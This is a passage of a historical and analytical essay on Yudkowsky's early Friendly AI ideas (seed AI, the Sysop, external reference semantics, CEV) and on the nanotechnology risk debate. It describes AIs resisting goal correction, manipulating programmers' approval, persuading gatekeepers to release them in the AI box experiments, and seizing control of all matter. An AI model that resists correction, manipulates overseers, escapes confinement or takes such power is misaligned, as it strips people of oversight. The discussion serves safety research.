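On 1 September 2000, five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan as obsolete. Timelines quotes his two reasons: the institute now existed, and a new version of his design paper "Coding a Transhuman AI", which he had rushed out in May, had changed his strategy. He now thought a small private team could do without the open-source industry the Plan had called for.

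Yudkowsky (2001) made a stronger argument against an open industry in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work that the institute published that June. He argued that with enough computing power, a project could reach AI by crude methods. Safety would then take up most of its programmers' effort, so a project that skipped the safety work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under those conditions, but not a hundred. Free code that every company could improve would have made a hundred projects more likely.

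The institute kept one piece of the Plan, the programming language Flare, which it began developing in July 2001 and cancelled in 2003. The private team did not form either. Timelines records that in April 2003 Yudkowsky was still looking for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book about rationality.

### The seed AI

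The programmers of a seed AI would directly code only its lowest layer, the "sensory modalities", which were the counterpart of the brain's visual cortex. The AI would form concepts from its experience in those modalities and build its thoughts from those concepts. It would practise on problems, learn to program, and then start to improve its own source code. Yudkowsky expected it to have large advantages over a brain. Its transistors would switch two billion times a second, while a neuron sends about two hundred signals in that time. It could also add hardware, inspect its own program and replay a train of thought in slow motion.

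He thought the final climb to superintelligence would most likely take weeks or hours, and that designers should plan for this even if they doubted it. To be cautious, someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but the engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious futurist would assume a slow climb, while anyone designing the AI's goals should assume a fast one.

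Nanotechnology would come soon after. An AI that could work out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one commercial laboratory, have another use it to make proteins, and so get its first molecular machines. This scenario leaves out many steps. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but this has not led to a molecular assembler.

### Defences and the Sysop

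Yudkowsky called the AI he hoped for a "Transition Guide". It would develop nanotechnology and whatever came after it safely, and bring humanity through.

Yudkowsky described a modest and an ambitious way for Friendly AI to reduce technological risk. In the modest version, AIs of roughly human ability work alongside human researchers. They willingly help develop defences against nanotechnological weapons but refuse to help develop the weapons, so the defences tend to arrive earlier. He offered this version mainly for readers who expected AIs to become ordinary citizens. He did not expect such a world to last, since a human-level AI running on a nanocomputer would be a superintelligence.

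The ambitious version was the Sysop, named after the operator of a computer system. An operating system stops one program from overwriting another's memory, and the Sysop would do something similar for all the matter in human space. It would block any attempt to kill, injure or alter you without your permission, but people could otherwise do as they liked. In Yudkowsky's example, somebody who tries to turn the mass they control into a laser aimed at your house gets an "illegal operation" error. In the Plan, he had been unable to think of a shield against military replicators. The Sysop was his way round this problem, because a system that already controlled all matter would not need a shield.

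He sketched how it might begin. The AI would develop nanotechnology by the fastest route, become the Sysop and spread its machines over the Earth. Every living person could then stay on Earth or upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System. Anyone who wanted to create a new person would have to hand over enough resources to support that person, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. The Sysop would also watch over the Earth in case somebody there started a war or built a mind to torture it. Worley wrote that the Sysop would protect against evil AIs after the Singularity.

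Yudkowsky took much of this picture from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded people live peacefully in many separate computers called polises, but he did not find that peace plausible. He argued that if attack is stronger than defence, sooner or later one of the AIs running these communities will be an aggressor and destroy the others. If defence is stronger, someone can torture trillions of people in a community that no one else can break into. He thought a single system underneath all the communities would prevent both.

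The argument from the cards works if attack is stronger than defence. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, independently of the rest. With a hundred AIs, the chance of at least one aggressor is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with 1% for a single AI. If defence is stronger, it is much less clear that one system is better, because a bad AI among a hundred ruins the lives of only its own inhabitants, while a bad Sysop ruins everyone's. Yudkowsky admitted that either attack or defence could prove stronger. He also said that the programmers should not build the Sysop in as a goal. A Friendly AI would choose many independent communities if they would work out better.

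### One system with final power

Some people objected that no Friendly AI would take so much power, even temporarily. Yudkowsky answered that the first AI to improve itself past the human level would have that power within reach whether or not it wanted it. He also distinguished having absolute physical power from ruling like a dictator, since a system might be able to do anything and still never do anything that people found obnoxious. He argued that humans are right to distrust concentrated power because evolution gave them a tendency to abuse it, but that an AI has no such ancestry. He concluded that a Transition Guide could rightly make itself as intelligent and powerful as possible, as fast as possible, but acknowledged that this held only if humans alone are corruptible by power.

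This is a reasonable answer to the fear of corruption, but a ruler with no appetite for power can still be wrong. In 2001, for example, Yudkowsky assumed that Friendliness consisted mainly of respecting each individual's wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he used to rule out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch" but was no longer sure, having thought about infants. A six-month-old has no desire to become a human adult, so a Sysop that enforced the 2001 rule literally might have turned every infant in the Solar System into something else, and their parents would have had no say.

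Yudkowsky could reply that a Friendly AI would notice the mistake, as he designed it to. But then the case for the Sysop depends on an AI that can correct its own goals, and on the people who start it. If a project found its AI rising rapidly to superintelligence, he wanted the project to call the institute's specialist on Friendliness. He wanted the specialist to tell nobody else, "including me", unless the public had become much calmer about the Singularity. The political objections to such a private guardian came later.

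### Why intelligence does not bring kindness

As a teenager, Yudkowsky assumed that a superintelligent mind would also be super-ethical, so nobody needed to design its goals. In 2004 he called this "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder", which he said he had made at sixteen. He had believed that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty. He reached that age in September 1999, so the admission came within a year or so of both the Plan and the institute's founding. Timelines dates his "naturalistic awakening" to 2000–2003, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

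The old belief was that there are moral truths which any sufficiently clever mind would discover, and that a mind which discovered them would act on them. Yudkowsky's arguments from 2001 onwards mostly count against the second claim.

*Creating Friendly AI* draws on evolutionary psychology to argue that complicated instincts do not appear in source code by themselves. Yudkowsky used this argument mainly to reassure people that an AI will not have selfishness, resentment or the urge to rebel unless its makers put them there, because these are products of human evolution. But compassion and a sense of fairness are products of human evolution too, so by the same argument an AI will not develop them by itself either.

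An AI will not necessarily acquire better goals as it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky pointed out that Gandhi could have decided to become evil but did not, because he cared about people and could see that they would be hurt. For the same reason, a Friendly AI able to rewrite its goals would keep them Friendly. The argument also implies that an AI with a worthless goal would keep that goal. In an example that Yudkowsky discussed in 2001, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the Solar System into computers to work on it. By 2004 he expected failures of this sort by default. In another of his examples, programmers reward an AI for making people smile, and it fills the Solar System with tiny smiling faces.

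Yudkowsky did not think people could safely confine such a machine. In 2001 he considered a superhuman AI with the wrong goals a total loss even if it was kept in a basement with only a text terminal. Timelines lists two "AI box" experiments in 2002 in which he tested this by playing an AI asking for release while another person played its gatekeeper. Both gatekeepers let him out. Two games between humans can't show how a superintelligence would fare, but they count against the idea that a gatekeeper only has to keep saying no.

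These arguments show that an AI would not automatically be kind. To conclude that a carelessly built AI would kill everyone, one must also assume that it would become powerful before anybody could correct it, so the case depends heavily on its capabilities growing quickly.

The change was gradual. In 2001 Yudkowsky still hoped there might be an objective morality. He cited Bostrom's ranking of eleven sudden routes to extinction, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth. He also predicted making an AI Friendly would take at most about a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. In 2004 he listed three tasks for Friendly AI and said "the hard part" was designing a goal framework "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

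### Creating Friendly AI

The technical proposal of 2001 begins with the problem of correcting an AI's goals. Suppose an AI has three goals and its programmers realise that one of them is a mistake. If the AI lets them delete that goal, its future self will pursue only two of the three. The AI therefore resists, because resisting better serves its present goals. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should treat its goals as guesses about something outside itself, namely what Friendliness really is. He called this "external reference semantics". A programmer's correction is then useful evidence for improving those guesses.

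He worked through an example. The AI starts out 90% confident that some action is Friendly. If the action is Friendly, the programmer will say so 80% of the time, call it unFriendly by mistake 0.01% of the time, and otherwise say nothing. If it is unFriendly, the programmer will say so 90% of the time, call it Friendly by mistake 1% of the time, and otherwise say nothing. Across 100,000 equally likely cases this gives:

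| | Programmer says "Friendly" | Programmer says "unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 |
| Action is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 |

The AI's confidence rises to 72,000 ÷ 72,100, or 99.86%, when the programmer says "Friendly", and falls to 9 ÷ 9,009, or 0.1%, when the programmer says "unFriendly". One remark can make the AI almost certain, even if it strongly believed the opposite before. Silence raises the confidence slightly, to 95.24%, because programmers are more likely to speak up about bad actions.

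An AI could still go wrong by taking the programmer's approval as its goal and rewiring the programmer's brain to approve of everything. Yudkowsky therefore wanted it to understand where its goals came from, which he called "causal validity semantics". The programmer's words count because a sane person had good reasons for typing them, so the AI should discount any that came from a slip of the finger or a false belief. As it matured, it would learn the principles behind the programmers' moral judgements, keep those that human beings share and drop the personal quirks. He expected that when the AI added up the wishes of all humanity, selfish wishes would cancel out, since everyone favours a different person, and wishes for fairness would reinforce one another.

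He also proposed a simple safeguard for any self-improving program. The program would count its own improvements. If it normally made about 1,000 a day, it would stop improving itself and call the programmers after 50,000 unchecked improvements, then save its state and shut down at 51,000. He pointed out that this would not catch an AI that made a few very large improvements.

Drexler praised the work for beginning to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots" in the picture of humanity's future. But it was a design on paper, and its foundation is shaky because the AI trusts the programmers' statements about Friendliness on the basis of their own typed assurance that they are trustworthy. Yudkowsky acknowledged this circular reasoning but did not think it was fatal. He called his main conclusion, that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, "very tentative".

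### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In 2004 Yudkowsky returned to the question of what the AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for what Fred would have chosen had he known the facts. He proposed that the first superintelligence should work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and it would shut down harmlessly if human wishes proved too chaotic to predict.

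CEV was to be a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else. Yudkowsky wanted to allow this because every other proposal he had seen fixed a few moral principles forever, even if the programmers had chosen wrongly. CEV also improved on his earlier answer about power, because it would give the programmers no larger vote than anyone else. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present opinions, so he had to follow that advice himself. The programmers could switch off a running CEV but could not steer it. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

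The proposal has serious gaps. It gives no method for extrapolating anyone's wishes, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. Human values might not converge, which LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists among the proposal's main problems. Even if they did, the result might be unpleasant. Yudkowsky allowed that if 80% of people were selfish at heart, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He thought that writing a bill of rights into the system to prevent this would amount to taking over the world. He also worried that an AI simulating people in enough detail to predict them might create new conscious people. He considered parts of the essay obsolete within two days of writing it, but the central idea lasted longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Tarleton (2010) still recommended that designers build a system to discover what goals people would want on reflection, rather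 than program in a moral theory.

### Speed and safety

The leverage argument had treated more intelligence as the general remedy for technological risk. Once the remedy could itself cause extinction, hurrying was no longer plainly good. Let *q* be the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology, and *f* the chance that it is Friendly if it does. The chance of a rescue is then *q* × *f*. The Plan had counted every Singularity as a success, which makes *f* equal to 1, so anything that raised *q* was an improvement. If *f* is lower and depends on careful work, hurrying helps only when it raises *q* by a larger factor than it lowers *f*. Suppose that it raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.7 but lowers *f* from 0.8 to 0.5. The chance of a rescue falls from 40% to 35%. (The figures are only an illustration; Yudkowsky gave none.)

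In 2001, Yudkowsky still thought AI was the best technology to tackle first, because success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He did not conclude that people should slow down, but he did change his rule for when to go ahead. A team should release its AI when the extra safety it could gain by waiting was small compared with the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime. His list of such catastrophes still included nanotechnological war, and now also included somebody else's unFriendly AI.

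Yudkowsky's other reason for not waiting was the growth in computing power. As computers improve, building an AI takes less skill, but making it Friendly takes as much understanding as before. Every year of delay therefore lets less capable people build a dangerous AI. By 2004 this was his main worry. He wrote that more computing power "helps not at all" with Friendliness, and he feared well-funded university and company researchers more than terrorists. His argument about hardware is sound but incomplete, because delay would also give researchers more time to think through a theory of Friendliness.

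In 2001 Yudkowsky opposed regulation as a response to the danger of AI. He expected legislators to demand unbreakable commands like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he considered useless against a mind that could rewrite itself. He did not believe anyone, even with the right theory, could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and whose requirements a court could check. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code, which those who did not understand the idea would follow by writing code that only looked organised. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge a project's work. But if a court could not tell whether an AI was Friendly, the public could not easily tell either, and this included the institute's own AI.

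## The nanotechnology deadline: relinquishment, defence and what happened

The case for hurrying to build a superhuman mind depended on molecular nanotechnology being close and on people having no other protection from it. Three months after Yudkowsky published the Plan, Bill Joy, a much better-known technologist, described the same danger and proposed the opposite remedy. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had written software for the Berkeley version of Unix. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that humanity should stop developing the most dangerous technologies, among which he counted intelligent machines.

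### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, so that a small group or even one person could use them to cause mass destruction. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and he saw no profit for them in publicising the dangers.

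After Joy spoke at a nanotechnology conference in 1989, physicists convinced him that assemblers might not work, or at least not soon. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical, and Joy decided that assemblers were quite likely within twenty years. The inference was weak because a molecule that works as a switch cannot build anything.

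Joy thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant holding back dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He rejected two alternatives. Some people wanted to colonise space, but he objected that this would leave most of humanity behind, and that the colonists might take their problems with them. Drexler had proposed an "active shield" of defensive nanomachines that would work as an immune system for the living world. Joy replied that nothing could stop the shield from attacking the biosphere, just as immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect.

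Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that pioneers them also arms its enemies. International conventions against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. The precedent is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that bans leave the work to worse people. But by Joy's reasoning, a country may be safer without discoveries that mostly help imitators, even when others cheat.

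Verification is a harder problem for his proposal. Inspectors can detect the radioactivity from a nuclear test, and nuclear work divides fairly well into civilian and military. The new technologies do not divide this way, so Joy wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale, a code of ethics for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowers willing to suffer serious personal consequences. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. His remedy also becomes less practical as the danger grows, because if one person's knowledge is enough to kill millions, inspectors have to watch everyone who might have it.

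### Guidelines and shields

Joy's alarm had begun with a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He accepted narrow bans, for example on replicators that could survive in nature, but wanted people to rely mainly on defences. He was encouraged that protective software had kept computer viruses, which also copy themselves, down to a nuisance. Joy had already pointed out the weakness of this comparison. A computer virus at worst disables a machine or a network, so a defence that lets a few through is good enough, but it may not be good enough against a replicator that eats plants.

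Drexler's Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded to prepare society for nanotechnology, published safety guidelines in 2000. Under these guidelines, developers should not build replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Developers could make the machines depend on instructions broadcast from outside and design them so that copying errors did not accumulate. The guidelines covered grey goo but not deliberate weapons. *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, an article that took Joy's worry seriously, called for the international arms control system to deal with those weapons.

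Yudkowsky agreed with Joy that shields would fail, at least against weapons, though his own rule of Nonsuppression forbade relinquishment. In a 1999 message he called active shields "a pipe dream". Two years earlier, a list member had asked who would win if billions of people were improving their defences against one person who wanted to kill them all. "The one that wants to kill," Yudkowsky answered. He thought a defence was more complicated than a weapon and took longer to develop. He also expected governments to see any attempt to build one as a threat to the balance of power, as they had with anti-missile systems, and to strike first.

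In March 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) told a mailing-list member that trying to prevent nanowar was hopeless in the long run. He advised delaying such a war for a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers and getting those computers to four AI researchers, including himself. He said he needed at least 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he treated as roughly the capacity of one human brain. He expected nanotechnology to provide this computing power, but the American supercomputer Summit exceeded it in 2018 with ordinary silicon chips.

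### Why nanowar looked less stable than nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence works when neither side can destroy all of the other's weapons in a surprise attack, because the victim can still destroy the attacker and neither side gains by starting a war. In an appendix to the Plan, Yudkowsky named the writings that had convinced him nanotechnology would end this deterrence. The most thorough is *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a Foresight conference in 1997.

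Gubrud began with the speed of an arms build-up. He supposed that a replicating factory might double in as little as fifteen minutes and that a country might go from nothing to the limits of its raw materials in about a day. If two countries double at the same rate and one starts late, the early one leads by a ratio of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If factories double every 15 minutes, an hour's delay gives a lead of 16 to 1, and two hours' delay gives 256 to 1. The late country catches up once its rival runs out of materials, so the rival has a few hours to win easily. Gubrud thought even a lead of a few to one might be enough. The lead depends heavily on the doubling time. If a factory takes a week to double, an hour's delay gives a lead of less than half a per cent, and diplomats have time to talk. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special equipment, such as vats of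 fluid.

He also expected first strikes to become more effective. Missile submarines had made the Cold War safer because nobody could find them all. Vast numbers of tiny sensors would find them, and the rivals' small machines would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit. An attacker could order all its machines to fire at the same moment. Because a warning cannot travel faster than light, each target would be hit before a warning from the others could reach it. This advantage would grow as the machines got closer together.

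Concealment would make it harder to know whether a war had begun. Gubrud imagined insect-sized devices slipping into a country and disabling its missiles. Yudkowsky suggested that nanomachines could link up into robots of any size and then "disintegrate into a cloud of dust if anyone comes looking". When someone asked why the threat of mutual destruction would not keep the peace again, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish member of the list, replied that it works when the participants are few and rational but fails if nobody can tell where an attack came from. He worried less about America and Russia than about some small group with a grievance.

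Yudkowsky argued in 1997 that three or four nanotechnological powers might be about as stable as the nuclear powers, with some allowance for the chance of a successful first strike. But because the machines could copy themselves at little cost, everybody could have them. More than a hundred owners would be like more than a hundred nuclear powers. This argument assumes that the first owners would fail to keep the technology to themselves.

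Nanotechnology might also help people survive a war. Billy Brown, another list member, argued that whether this makes war less likely depends on what survives. If only the missiles survive, the threat of retaliation deters an attack. If a whole nation can live miles underground and rebuild afterwards, a ruthless government may decide that it can risk a war. IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* adds an economic concern, which is that molecular manufacturing could let countries do without the trade that now makes them depend on one another.

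A list member who signed himself Robert disagreed, arguing that abundance would remove the causes of war. He suggested that China and Taiwan could settle their dispute by building a second Taiwan and moving everybody there, but did not explain why the Taiwanese would agree to move. Gubrud expected new conflicts over resources in space and under the sea. Other critics doubted the forecasts themselves. In 2000 the Institute for Global Futures Research complained that Thomas McCarthy, whom the Plan also cites, kept writing what nanotechnology *will* do without overwhelming evidence. HCSS's *Future Issue Nanotechnology* (2008), a Dutch review of 59 foresight studies, found that new weapons might make much of the old stockpile obsolete, but that it was unclear whether an arms race would follow.

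Gubrud drew a different lesson from his analysis than Yudkowsky did. He wanted treaties, starting with a ban on weapons in space, and eventually an integrated international security system. A secret laboratory is hard to find, but he thought countries could verify that nobody was mass-producing weapons if they let one another monitor their territory. He also warned that advanced AI could cause the same instability without assemblers, by running factories and armies that no longer needed people. One of his worst cases was the order the Plan aimed for, with assemblers arriving after advanced AI, because AI would then speed up the weapons work. Gubrud was picturing AI that generals command, while Yudkowsky was picturing a mind with a conscience that nobody commands, so their disagreement depends on which kind people would build.

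### Drexler against Smalley

All of this mattered only if someone could build an assembler. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought nobody could. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. First, placing one atom precisely requires controlling the atoms around it too, which takes several manipulators in a space about a nanometre wide. The manipulators are also made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. Second, they would be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a manipulator may not come off in the right place. The Foresight Institute quotes his conclusion that the job would require "magic fingers".

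Drexler answered in an open letter, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the resulting exchange in December 2003. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the four letters. Drexler wrote that his machines had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already do chemistry without them. His machines would bring together whole reactive molecules, in which each atom's bonds to its neighbours are enough to hold it.

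Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, so a machine that used them could not make anything that water destroys. He added that living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler meant something like an enzyme that worked without water, Smalley said, it would involve "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to explain it.

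In his second letter, Drexler described a factory in which conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as random motion in a liquid does in ordinary chemistry. They would hold two molecules at the right angle and let them collide more than a trillion times a second, while keeping them away from anything else they might react with. He calculated that such a device could perform about a million reactions a second with well-chosen molecules, as reliably as a computer flips its switches. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose another reaction or product.

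Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together, and that chemistry is similar. Many atoms have to move along a particular path during a reaction, but a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. Pushing molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want. To get the right one, you need a large group of atoms around the molecules to guide them, as an enzyme does. He suspected that the reactions that would work without this guidance made up "a very, very short list".

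By the end, the two men disagreed mainly about the length of this list, which only experiments can settle. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) reported that Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought Smalley had failed to show why Drexler's scheme could not work. The New Atlantis (2004) agreed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler. Phoenix was an ally of Drexler's, but both verdicts are fair. They do not show that anyone could build the factory, or when. More usefully, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make.

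*Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler, changed the picture of the danger by arguing that manufacturing does not need the free self-copying machines of Drexler's early proposals. A desktop factory could double production by making the parts for another factory, although no machine in it could move about, live off natural materials or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler wanted to ban free replicators altogether, but they were more concerned about weapons, which would be easier to build than grey goo and would attract more money. Gubrud's arithmetic still applies, since factories that build factories double just as replicators do.

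### Molecular manufacturing in 2026

Nobody had built an assembler or a molecular factory by the end of 2026, though researchers had performed some of the individual steps. In 2003 a group in Osaka used only the mechanical force of a microscope tip to pull single atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back. In 2013 chemists in Manchester built a molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order, far more slowly than a ribosome does. By 2025 researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies could repeatedly remove single hydrogen atoms from a microscope probe by bringing it up to specially designed molecules on a silicon surface. These results show that positioning molecules mechanically can produce a chosen reaction, but the list of such reactions is still short. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, had expected molecular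 assembly to be helping to end poverty by the 2020s.

AI is speeding up protein engineering, a route that Drexler recommended in 2003. Programs can now design proteins that do not exist in nature. But most of these proteins work in water, so they belong to the kind of chemistry that Smalley accepted. The step from there to dry, hard materials has still to be made.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and notes that the last century's research produced the atomic bomb, biological weapons and drones. Laboratory work may slow this down. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, one participant agreed that humans would not develop nanotechnology soon and thought that building the laboratories for large-scale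 research could alone take more than a year. If AI does have to develop it, nanotechnology will come after superhuman AI, and the race that Yudkowsky feared in 2000 will not happen.

### The argument without its deadline

Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020. Missing that whole range is a much worse error than missing his 2010 midpoint, which a forecaster should expect to pass without a result about half the time. One cause may have been the loose use of the word "nanotechnology". He moved his date forward partly because of large new investments, but *The nanobot will always get through* (2007) observed that most of what people called nanotechnology was closer to advanced chemistry than to Drexler's machines. Drexler wrote in 2003 that scattered research projects would never add up to a molecular factory without a coordinated engineering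 effort. Gubrud's 1997 paper, which persuaded Yudkowsky of the danger, did not support the date either, since Gubrud wrote that "there isn't any race and no one is even close".

This error matters because the deadline was the reason to accept risks with AI. If a team had cut corners on safety to finish by 2010, it would have endangered everyone to prevent a war that was not coming.

The rest of the argument does not depend on assemblers. Another technology might let small groups kill on a vast scale, and Joy had already named engineered plagues as an example. A pathogen copies itself, is easy to hide and may leave no trace of who released it. But it would not disarm an enemy, since it takes days or weeks to spread and leaves missiles intact, and it may spread back to the country that released it. Gubrud's reasons for a state to strike first therefore mostly do not apply, but Sandberg's worry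 about small groups does. People also know a good deal about defending against disease with vaccines, clean air and early detection, which makes it harder to claim that only a superhuman mind could help.

The calculation also changes when the danger has no known date. Suppose that other technologies carry a 0.2% risk of destroying civilisation each year. Waiting twenty years would then carry about a 4% risk of catastrophe. If an AI built today had a 50% chance of being Friendly, waiting would be worthwhile as long as it raised that chance above 52%. With an annual risk of 3%, waiting would have to raise it above 92%. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought he knew roughly when the danger would arrive. Anyone who bases the argument on pathogens instead of nanotechnology has to estimate the annual risk, and there is no agreed way to do that.

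## How much does more intelligence help?

Without a nanotechnology deadline, the case for superhuman AI rests largely on the Singularity Institute's leverage argument, the claim that adding intelligence is the most efficient way to reduce technological risk. It combines the idea that smarter minds will soon make still smarter ones with the idea that smarter minds can change the world quickly. Either could be true without the other. A program might improve itself enormously and still have to wait years for the results of a medical trial. An AI no smarter than a good engineer might never design a better successor but still change a great deal if a company ran a million copies of it.

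### Intelligence as a lever

The best-known defence of the claim is *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for a 2008 book on global catastrophes. He thought people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them picture Einstein, when they should picture humans compared with other animals. He wrote that the range from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on the range from amoeba to human.

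Yudkowsky argued that intelligence includes more than book learning, which may be no match for a gun or for money. People needed intelligence to invent guns and use money. Charm, strategy and salesmanship also come from the brain, and running a company takes human intelligence. Early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day drive tanks. He therefore warned against picturing a superhuman AI as just an excellent chess player, since it might also be far better than people at persuasion and long-term planning. If it was Friendly, he expected it to help with nearly any other problem.

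The comparison with other species shows that a certain kind of mind makes great power possible, but it gives little evidence about how quickly that power comes. People with brains much like ours lived for a hundred thousand years or more before anybody built a tank. Yudkowsky (2013) himself pointed out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that essentially the same brain produced all the technology in known history. A modern engineer can do more than a Stone Age hunter because of accumulated knowledge, tools and the help of millions of other people. An AI would start with much of that knowledge. It might also add to it quickly, but that claim needs a separate argument.

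Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the institute's research staff, said in her 2009 talk *Shaping the intelligence explosion* that "Intelligence is like leverage." She argued that an intelligent being may begin with very little physical power, but it can use that power to get tools and use the tools to get more power. The current arrangement of things is the best one for hardly any goal. A being with almost any goal therefore has a reason to rearrange them, and a smarter one will find better arrangements and better ways to reach them. Salamon's example was an AI that controls only the pixels on a screen. If it can persuade the people who look at the screen, it can use their arms and legs, and eventually it can build machines that make those people unnecessary.

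Salamon claimed in the talk that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save everyone. So by 2009 the institute was using the idea of leverage to show how much was at stake, and no longer assumed that more intelligence would make people safer. The comparison with a lever is also limited because Archimedes, whom Salamon mentioned, said he would need a place to stand as well as a lever to move the Earth. An AI similarly needs electricity, chips, materials, data and people willing to act on its advice. Much of the later criticism is about whether these would run short.

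### Can smarter minds keep making smarter ones?

Good had simply asserted that each improved machine would make the next improvement easy enough for the gains to continue. A short formula makes it clearer what he was assuming. Let *I* be an AI's ability, and suppose that it rises at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*a*

The constant *c* sets the initial pace. The exponent *a* measures how strongly present ability speeds up further progress. If *a* is 0, ability rises at a constant rate. If *a* is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles the speed of improvement.

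Suppose that ability starts at 1 and that *c* is 0.5 per year, so that growth begins at a rate of 50% a year in every case. The AI then takes this long to reach various multiples of its first ability:

| Exponent *a* | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 years | 8.6 years | 122 years | about 4,000 years |
| 1 | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years | 27.6 years |
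| 1.5 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years | just under 4 years |

When *a* is below 1, ability keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *a* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. When *a* is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after 1/((*a* − 1) · *c*) years, or four years in this example. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying before then. The first column matters most for forecasting, because the three cases differ by only about six months at the first doubling, even though their futures are very different.

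*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains what determines the exponent in a model that economists use. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a number β measures how fast this happens. Researchers who work at the same time also duplicate one another's efforts, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. A second number, λ, measures how much the extra researchers still add. With a fixed number of human researchers, *a* equals 1 − β, which is below 1. But if the researchers are programs, every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more of them, and the exponent becomes

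*a* = 1 + λ − β

Growth is then explosive whenever λ is greater than β. In this model, *I* is the efficiency of the software, so the explosion produces more workers rather than cleverer ones.

The formula also assumes that each improvement starts helping with the next one immediately. Real improvements come in rounds. Training a new model can take months, and designing a new way to make chips can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a proof that if no round can be shorter than some minimum, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however much each round adds. The rounds would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Infinitely many rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on fit into two years, but the total has no limit if they last 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

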